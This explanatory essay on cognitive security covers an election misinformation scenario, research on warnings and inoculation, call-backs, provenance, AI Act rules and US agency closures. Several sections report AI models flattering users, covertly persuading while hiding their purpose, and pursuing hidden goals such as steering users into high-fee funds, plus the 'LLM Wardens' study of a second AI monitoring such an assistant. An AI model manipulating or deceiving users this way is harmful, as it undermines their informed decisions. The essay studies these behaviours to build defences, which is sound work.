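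Voters can check a chatbot's answer on their state's official election website, but in tests by the States United Democracy Center, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters there less than half the time.

### One false claim, from entry to effect

About 1,000 people in the county plan to vote in person at Riverside School. The school was closed for building work at the last election, so its voters went to the library. This year the school is open again, but a local newspaper's article about the move to the library is still online.

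On Wednesday a resident asks a chatbot where to vote. It finds the old article and answers "the library". She posts this in a neighbourhood group to be helpful. Two neighbours check with the same chatbot, get the same answer and confirm her post. Readers now see what look like three independent sources, but all three rely on the same old article.

On Friday a voter phones the election office. A temporary clerk, with other callers waiting, asks an AI assistant instead of checking the official list. The clerk then confirms the library, which gives the claim the office's authority.

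So far nobody has meant any harm. On Saturday somebody who wants fewer votes from that neighbourhood notices the confusion and circulates a forged notice with the county's seal. The office now has an opponent who can change the story. If the office proves that the school is open, the opponent may circulate another notice claiming that a burst pipe has closed it.

The following shares are invented, but they show how the office could estimate the damage.

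| Stage | Share who reach it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to vote at the school | | 1,000 |
| Come across the claim | 30% | 300 |
| Believe it | 50% | 150 |
| Go to the library | 80% | 120 |
| Fail to reach the school before the polls close | 25% | 30 |

Thirty people lose their vote. Halving any one of the shares would halve the loss, and some are easier to change than others. If a worker at the library directed people to the school, the last share might fall from 25 to 5 per cent, and only six people would lose their vote, although all 150 would still have believed the claim when they left home. When the harm is an action, a safeguard can work even after people have been deceived, as two-factor login does after somebody has given away a password.

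A countermeasure can also do damage. Suppose the office warns all 100,000 voters in the county that false information about polling places is circulating. If one in 1,000 finds this too confusing and stays home, the warning prevents 100 people from voting and saves at most 30 votes. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) described a similar danger from chatbots, whose many small errors could frustrate voters until they gave up.

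*CIA+TA* has a formula that allows for this:

remaining risk = original risk × (1 − effectiveness)

Effectiveness is 1 for a perfect defence, 0 for a useless one, and negative for one that increases the loss. Even if the county's warning saved all 30 votes, the loss would rise from 30 to 100, giving an effectiveness of about −2.3. The paper includes negative values because some defences made AI systems' errors worse in its tests.

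To notice the problem in time, the office would also need a way to pool what callers asked, such as a shared log. If 2 per cent of the 300 people who came across the claim phoned, the office would get six calls. If a different clerk took each call, they might not realise without a log that all six callers had asked about the same school. Most callers would be people with doubts, since those who were sure would have no reason to phone.

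The staff could also ask the chatbots the question, but asking once is not enough. If a chatbot gave the wrong address 6 per cent of the time, they would have to ask it roughly 50 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake. They should also ask in Spanish, because in the October test 32 per cent of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

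The two older threat models would have missed most of this.

| How voters could end up at the library, or at home | In the cyber model? | In the OPSEC model? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes the address on the county's website | Yes | No |
| An outsider learns when the phones are understaffed and times a hoax to match | No | Yes |
| An old but once accurate article stays online | No | No |
| A chatbot repeats the article | No | No |
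| A neighbour passes the answer on in good faith | No | No |
| Somebody forges a notice with the county's seal | Sometimes, as impersonation | No |
| A clerk confirms the address from an AI assistant | No | No |
| Conflicting answers persuade people not to vote | No | No |

A thorough security team might add some of these to its own list, and would then be doing cognitive security under another name. Cybersecurity and operational security also remain necessary, because a break-in would make the false claim far more convincing. If an intruder put the library's address on the county's website, perhaps 60 per cent of the school's voters would see it and 95 per cent of those would believe it. With the other shares unchanged, 114 people would lose their vote instead of 30.

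## Defences, their measured effects and who may use them

In the election example, a worker outside the library saved 24 of the 30 votes without teaching anyone to recognise a false claim. Other defences train people, change the procedures they follow, mark what they read or alter the AI models they talk to. Researchers have mostly tested training and warnings, which suit experiments because they can be withheld from half the participants.

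### Training and warnings

*Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) tested the shortest lesson, which took three minutes and taught 76 Americans to think about a problem before asking an AI and to check important answers with an independent source. Another 75 had a lesson of the same length on passwords, backups and software updates. Both groups then answered the same 18 questions. The first group scored 65.3 per cent and the second 57.4 per cent.

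Only two of the five skills tested clearly improved: checking that information is authentic, and ethical responsibility. Aydin marked the ethical questions partly by whether people applied the principles in the lesson, which favoured those who had just heard it. The questions used written scenarios rather than live deceptions, and Aydin did not retest anyone later.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings about AI persuasion in two larger experiments, with 3,208 Americans who discussed politics with a chatbot. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in their views by 48 per cent, or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which way the model would argue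 made no clear difference. Trust in AI did not fall significantly.

The wording of AI labels matters. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In the week before that rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a label on 1,500 British adults, who talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

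| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose | 6.3 |

The plain label added almost no information, since at least 98 per cent of every group knew they were talking to an AI. Revealing the AI's instructions halved the effect, but a dishonest campaign would not reveal them voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also expect disclosures to become less effective as people get used to seeing them.

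Warnings seem to do less against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an agreeable chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less, but were about as sure as the others that they were in the right, and no more willing to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere. A company that added such a banner could wrongly conclude that it had dealt with the problem.

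A warning can also weaken persuasion that people would benefit from. Costello and colleagues ran experiments in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, and an effective warning there would have left more people with false beliefs. Orchinik and Rand used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their result doesn't show that the warning improved anyone's judgment.

Practical exercises are another option. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants role-played an AI model in training, then met a persuasive AI that, for example, asked for a donation or recommended a hotel. The exercise reduced the odds of persuasion by 42 per cent, so if half of untrained people gave in, about 37 per cent of trained people would. The result was only just statistically significant.

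### How quickly training fades

"Inoculation" means showing people a weakened example of a manipulation technique and explaining how it works. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran a series of experiments with 11,759 participants and followed people for about a month. The effects below are in standard deviations.

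| Format | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one misleading claim on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game about six manipulation techniques | 0.78 | 0.24, possibly chance | No clear effect |
| Short video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured in this experiment | 0.23 |

The text lost nearly half its effect in eight days. The video started with a smaller effect but kept more of it. Maertens and colleagues write that video effects lost statistical significance within two weeks. This doesn't fit the figure in the table, so it is uncertain how long the video's effect lasts.

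Protection lasted longest in people who remembered the lesson. People who saw a second video on spotting emotional manipulation still showed the full effect after 29 days. A second video that only reminded people of the danger added little. An election office with money for one round of training should probably provide it in the last week before the vote, when the false claims are likely to circulate.

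### Why more doubt is not better reasoning

People who doubt everything are less likely to believe true claims as well as false ones. In an invented example, a reader sees 100 claims, 95 of them true, and accepts 80 per cent of the true claims and 40 per cent of the false ones. Training then cuts both rates by 10 percentage points.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 76 of 95 | 66.5 of 95 |
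| False claims rejected | 3 of 5 | 3.5 of 5 |
| Claims judged correctly | 79 | 70 |

For every 200 claims read, the trained reader rejects one more false claim and 19 more true ones than before training. A researcher who measured only belief in false claims would report that the training had worked. A test with equal numbers of true and false claims would not show this harm either, because the reader would get 70 per cent right both before and after training.

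More doubt can still be worthwhile if one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. In this example, the training is worthwhile only if accepting a false claim does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. That could be true of a request to transfer $25 million, but it is unlikely to be true of most news.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell true from false from the general tendency to accept claims. The standard measure of ability is

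d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes 0.84. The reader's d′ is 1.09 before the training and 1.05 after. The reader's ability has hardly changed, but they now demand more evidence before accepting anything.

Two large reanalyses of earlier experiments used this theory and reached opposite conclusions. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people. In that analysis, inoculation games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments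 with 30,530 people. In that analysis, inoculation and media literacy training made people more suspicious overall without improving their ability to tell reliable from unreliable news.

The second analysis covered a wider range of training, which may explain some of the disagreement. Two of Simchon's co-authors, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, also worked on the inoculation experiments by Maertens and colleagues, so they were partly assessing a method they had helped to develop, though that doesn't make their result wrong. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes their result as a direct rebuttal of an earlier reanalysis of only eight studies.

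In the second analysis, paying people for correct answers improved their discernment without making them stricter. Some people may therefore be able to judge news better than they usually do but lack a reason to try. A newspaper can't pay readers for every correct judgment, but an employer can give staff time to check and avoid punishing late answers.

### Checks before irreversible actions

The Arup employee contacted head office only after making the payments. A call-back can prevent a loss only if the employee makes it before paying and uses a number from the company's own directory, because criminals choose the numbers in their messages. Such a call-back works against even a perfect imitation of a voice or face, since the employee doesn't have to judge whether the voice or face is real.

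Requiring two people to approve a payment helps if they check it separately. Suppose each approver catches 80 per cent of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, both miss one fraud in 25. If they join the same fake video conference and are deceived together, they may miss one in five, the same as a single approver.

A delay gives other people time to discover the lie. An investor who waited for confirmation would have avoided losing money on the false White House message or the Emulex release, but would have lost money whenever bad news was true. Delays therefore work better for actions that people can't undo and seldom need to hurry, such as changing a supplier's bank details or deleting an archive.

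These incidents show how such checks could work, but not how often they do. A proper trial would count the frauds the checks stopped, the genuine work they delayed and the times busy staff skipped them. The time required seems modest for large payments. If a call-back takes ten minutes, a firm that makes 1,000 large transfers a year would spend about 167 hours a year on call-backs. Applying the same rule to every email would leave staff little time for other work.

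### Signed files and detectors

Provenance systems record where a file came from. The best-known standard, Content Credentials, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed history of how a picture was made and edited. The news agency whose account posted the false White House message could have signed its announcements with a key kept separately from its Twitter password. The hijackers could not then have signed the false message, but readers and trading programs would have had to notice the missing signature.

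Signed provenance records currently do more to support genuine material than to expose forgeries. Most genuine files have no signature, and websites often remove the record when they process an upload, so a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery. A witness with signed footage of a bribe can better rebut an official who calls it fake, as long as the signature scheme remains secure.

Detectors instead look for signs that an AI made a file. Even an accurate detector can flag mostly genuine files when fakes are rare. If one video in 100 is fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but also flags 5 per cent of the genuine videos, it will flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine videos out of every 10,000. About 85 per cent of the flagged videos would be genuine, so the detector would be more useful for choosing which videos a person should examine than for removing videos automatically.

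An "AI-generated" label also doesn't indicate whether a claim is true. It made no difference in the conversations Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied, but they note that it may be more useful on social media, where people often can't tell who or what produced a post.

### Changing and testing the model

Developers can protect users who never read warnings by making models more candid. A one-line instruction to argue accurately made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. To reduce flattery, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models to present several perspectives, or to help users think through a quarrel by asking questions before offering a view, but they tested neither idea. A commercial obstacle is that people in other experiments liked accurate models less.

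Testing for manipulation before release would show whether such changes work. The tests should measure accuracy as well as changes of opinion, and include long conversations, where a small bias can accumulate. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites one attempt to provide shared tests, a 2026 benchmark called ImpactBench that evaluates AI's effects on people.

Developers are badly placed to be the only judges of their own models. OpenAI launched its flattering update despite some testers' doubts. An independent evaluator would have had no launch to protect, but outsiders need early access to the model and enough participants to detect small effects. They also can't observe months of ordinary use unless the company shares data or users volunteer their conversations.

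### A second AI that watches the first

Another defence is to give the user an adviser. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people use an AI assistant to help them make decisions such as whom to hire, which fund to invest in and how much access to give a coding program. In half the conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high broker fees. Some participants had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private warnings but couldn't block or change what the assistant wrote.

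The warden reduced the manipulative assistant's success rate from 65.4 per cent to 30.4 per cent. It helped most with investments, where it cut the rate by 45 percentage points, and least with hiring, where the 19-point reduction may have been due to chance. The warden was an older and weaker model than the assistant it monitored, which is encouraging because a defender may not have access to a model as good as the attacker's.

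Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models played the users. Wardens reduced manipulation from 34.7 to 12.3 per cent. These results are useful for comparing wardens but weaker as evidence about people, because the assistant manipulated people much more often than it did the simulated users.

The warden also made people distrust honest assistants. When the assistant had no hidden goal, the warden lowered the share of participants who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, for example, it wrongly classified an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the choice.

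Whether the warden is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulative assistants are. Let *p* be their share. If every wrong decision costs the same, the warden does more good than harm when

35.0 × p > 8.6 × (1 − p)

This requires *p*, the share of conversations that involve hidden manipulation, to be above about 20 per cent. Few people probably face that much, so a warden that was always on might do more harm than good. But some of its false alarms were harmless. People who refused a coding assistant access to a whole folder often offered to upload the one file it needed, which is good security practice. A warden could also warn users only when money, passwords or other high stakes were involved.

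Using varied sources is a simpler way to get a second opinion. Suppose that two AI assistants are each wrong about one question in 20. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them will be wrong on nearly 10 per cent of questions, and the user can see from their disagreement that the answer needs checking. Both will be wrong on only one question in 400. If both rely on the same outdated newspaper article, however, they will agree on the wrong answer and the user will have no reason to check it. Two brands of chatbot may therefore not be independent sources. Ginis and Klein recommend spending time with people who think differently but share one's standards of evidence, and keeping track of how one's own beliefs change. They consider such habits necessary but far from sufficient.

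### Who should organise the defence?

Ginis and Klein propose a counterpart to Project Glasswing for the human mind. Dozens of organisations support Glasswing, which has $100 million to find and repair software flaws. The counterpart would test AI models for flattery, persuasive power and influence on behaviour before wide release, and would require openness from systems that write to large numbers of people, especially systems that tailor their messages. Ginis and Klein cite existing rules on medical claims, financial services and advertising to children as precedents.

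Minds can't be patched like software, but the testing and openness that Ginis and Klein propose apply to AI products, which companies can change.

Some AI safety researchers make a similar case for independent evaluation, and for making companies legally liable for the harm their systems cause. A company that had to pay for such harm would have a strong reason to look for it early. These researchers also want companies to disclose what they reward during training and how their models behave in long conversations. Child-safety campaigners are potential allies, since many of the clearest cases of harm so far involve children.

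Liability works only if somebody can establish what caused the harm, which is hard when a vulnerable person has used a chatbot for months. Companies may also settle before a court decides. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a Reuters report that in January 2026 Google and an AI firm settled a Florida mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide. A settlement may compensate a family, but it leaves other companies uncertain about what the law requires.

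The AI Act goes further than disclosure: since February 2025, Article 5 has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's aim or only its effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

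These conditions protect ordinary advertising and argument from the ban, but they also make the ban hard to apply to slight influence on many people. The covert assistant that Velez and colleagues tested barely moved opinions, and nobody could identify which users had made a different decision because of it, let alone show that it had significantly harmed them. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate. EU rules on political advertising already require advertisers to name their sponsors. Those rules don't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see them as a better model than a label that only identifies an AI.

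The EU Institute for Security Studies, a research agency, wants governments to do more. Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, propose measures at three levels:

- Strategic: assess threats to people's perception and judgment in defence planning, and push back against hostile campaigns, as Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency does.
- Operational: set up a civil and military group of scientific advisers, and invest in teaching media literacy and awareness of bias.
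- Tactical: train teams that can deploy quickly to protect the data of civilians, soldiers and journalists, partly because hostile states publish private data to intimidate people.

Catena and colleagues recommend separating illegitimate influence from ordinary argument by looking for deception about the source or purpose, an intention to harm, disruption out of proportion to any benefit, and covert interference. These criteria are more specific than a ban on "manipulation", though officials would still have to judge people's intentions. Catena and colleagues don't estimate how much their measures would achieve. Protecting journalists' data seems the safest place to start, since it is useful whatever one thinks of the other measures.

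### The American closures

The United States has gone in the opposite direction. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered the closure of the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which investigated covert foreign campaigns. According to Defense One (2025), she did so to free resources for more pressing priorities and to end the risk of "further weaponization" and abuses by prosecutors. That month, the government also put staff at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, on leave, including people who worked on foreign disinformation and a team of ten regional election security advisers, according to Michigan Public (2025).

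In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation. The office had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, whose funding Congress had let lapse a few months earlier. In *To protect free speech the censorship industrial complex must be dismantled*, Rubio (2025) complained that the previous administration had kept the same staff under a new name.

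The effects were visible before the 2026 midterm elections. *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that states and companies were getting less federal help. *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a CNN report that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016. Intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns, but found it harder to pass on what they knew. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) describes how some states tried to fill the gap.

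These reports document a loss of staff and communication, not an increase in false beliefs. It is also hard to say how much the closed offices had protected anyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* explains that too many factors affect voters for researchers to isolate the effect of an influence operation. It also distinguishes influence, which aims to change voters' or politicians' views and actions, from interference, which disrupts voting or counting. Deciding which foreign-backed arguments Americans should hear about, and with what warning, raises far more questions about free speech than protecting a voter database from interference does.

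### Censorship and paternalism

The free-speech objection is strongest when officials act indirectly. Officials can silence a newspaper without banning it. If they call it a source of disinformation, advertisers may leave without any court hearing the editor's side. NCLA, a legal group representing the conservative outlet the Daily Wire and others, says in *Daily Wire v. State Department Secretary Rubio Announcement* (2025) that its clients are still suffering from blacklisting and lost advertising that the State Department promoted. In *Chairman Mast applauds ending Biden era censorship program* (2025), the House Foreign Affairs Committee calls for permanent legal safeguards against such conduct.

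Any government that can define threats to clear thinking can include its critics among them, and its successors inherit the same powers. Calling the work "security" makes it easier to include critics, because officials can keep their evidence secret. *The Future of Cognitive Security as the new SIXTH Domain Battleground*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, acknowledges that states may compromise their own principles if they shape public narratives to protect people from manipulation.

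Defenders of this work reply that much of it involved sharing information, not giving orders. According to Lawfare, the FBI task force sometimes gave social media companies information they could use if they chose. The difference matters, but a company may find it hard to ignore a suggestion from an agency that could investigate it. Officials could reduce the pressure by publishing their requests and limiting them to false identities, stolen accounts and wrong voting instructions. They could then expose a foreign agent posing as a local voter without judging the agent's opinions.

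Paternalism is a separate objection, because even an honest government might treat adults as unable to think for themselves. *The Ethics of Cognitive Security* (Buzzell, 2023) sets out the liberal view that people need freedom to find out which opinions are correct and which information is valuable, because nobody knows in advance. A state that removed bad arguments could also remove criticism that would reveal its own mistakes.

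Buzzell rejects most of the paternalism objection. He argues that people depend on a shared information environment much as they depend on a natural one, so looking after it can serve a public interest rather than correct individuals' choices. He would rather address the causes of disinformation, even if this takes more substantial interference, than filter false claims after they appear. His example is a hospital explosion in Gaza in October 2023. Conflicting accounts spread around the world within hours, and by the time evidence accumulated, many people distrusted the sources that provided it.

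The comparison with pollution is limited because chemists can measure lead in drinking water, but researchers have no agreed measure of a healthy public debate. Buzzell accepts that any account of a healthy debate would be tentative and need continuing public discussion. His argument supports funding local reporting or keeping public records open more strongly than it supports letting an agency decide which ideas are toxic.

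Many of the defences with measured effects restrict no speech. A warden lets every message through, and a person who finds it annoying can switch it off. A call-back prevents a transfer without restricting anyone's opinions. Disclosing a chatbot's instructions adds information to the conversation, although a legal duty to disclose them would compel the company to speak. An election office can publish the right address and station a worker outside the wrong building without asking anyone to delete a post.

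These defences won't stop every harm. The people who most need a warden may be the least likely to use one, and a warning label does little to help a blackmail victim. But governments can try these defences first, and keep legal bans for fraud, threats, impersonation and other conduct they can define without deciding which political claims are true.

### Research that could cause the harm it studies

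A registry of manipulation techniques would also be useful to manipulators, as would a public test such as the one Wachowiak and colleagues released, which contains 14 situations in which a model pursues a hidden goal. A developer could use the test to train a model to guard against manipulation or to manipulate people more effectively. The dispute over simulated people raises the same problem.

Software researchers often keep a flaw secret until its maintainer has fixed it. No one can patch a human weakness in the same way, so if researchers discovered an unusually powerful form of persuasion, it might never become safe to publish. But keeping it secret would leave the public unable to prepare, and would give those who knew it an advantage over everyone else.

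Publishing information about familiar tricks probably helps the public more than it helps criminals, because swindlers already know about urgency, flattery and false authority, and many of their victims don't recognise these in time. Inoculation can teach people the signs of a trick without supplying its most effective version. Researchers can also publish how often an attack succeeded and share the exact prompts only with vetted evaluators. Withholding the prompts makes the results harder for others to check, so researchers should do it only for methods that work much better than the known ones.

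Testing people without their consent is harder to defend. The members of the Reddit forum had not agreed to debate with invented trauma counsellors, and deceiving strangers in a study meant to help prevent manipulation is itself manipulation. Companies can raise the same problem when they compare versions of a chatbot on their users without telling them, even if they call it product improvement.

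But asking for consent can distort the results. Orchinik and Rand's warning of only a few sentences cut persuasion by about half. A consent form that announces a study of persuasion might have a similar effect, so experiments on willing participants could underestimate how much unsuspecting people are persuaded. Researchers can instead describe the possibility of persuasion in general terms, explain everything afterwards and let participants withdraw their data, as Wachowiak and colleagues did. A period of normal use beforehand, as in Velez and colleagues' experiment, may also make participants less wary.
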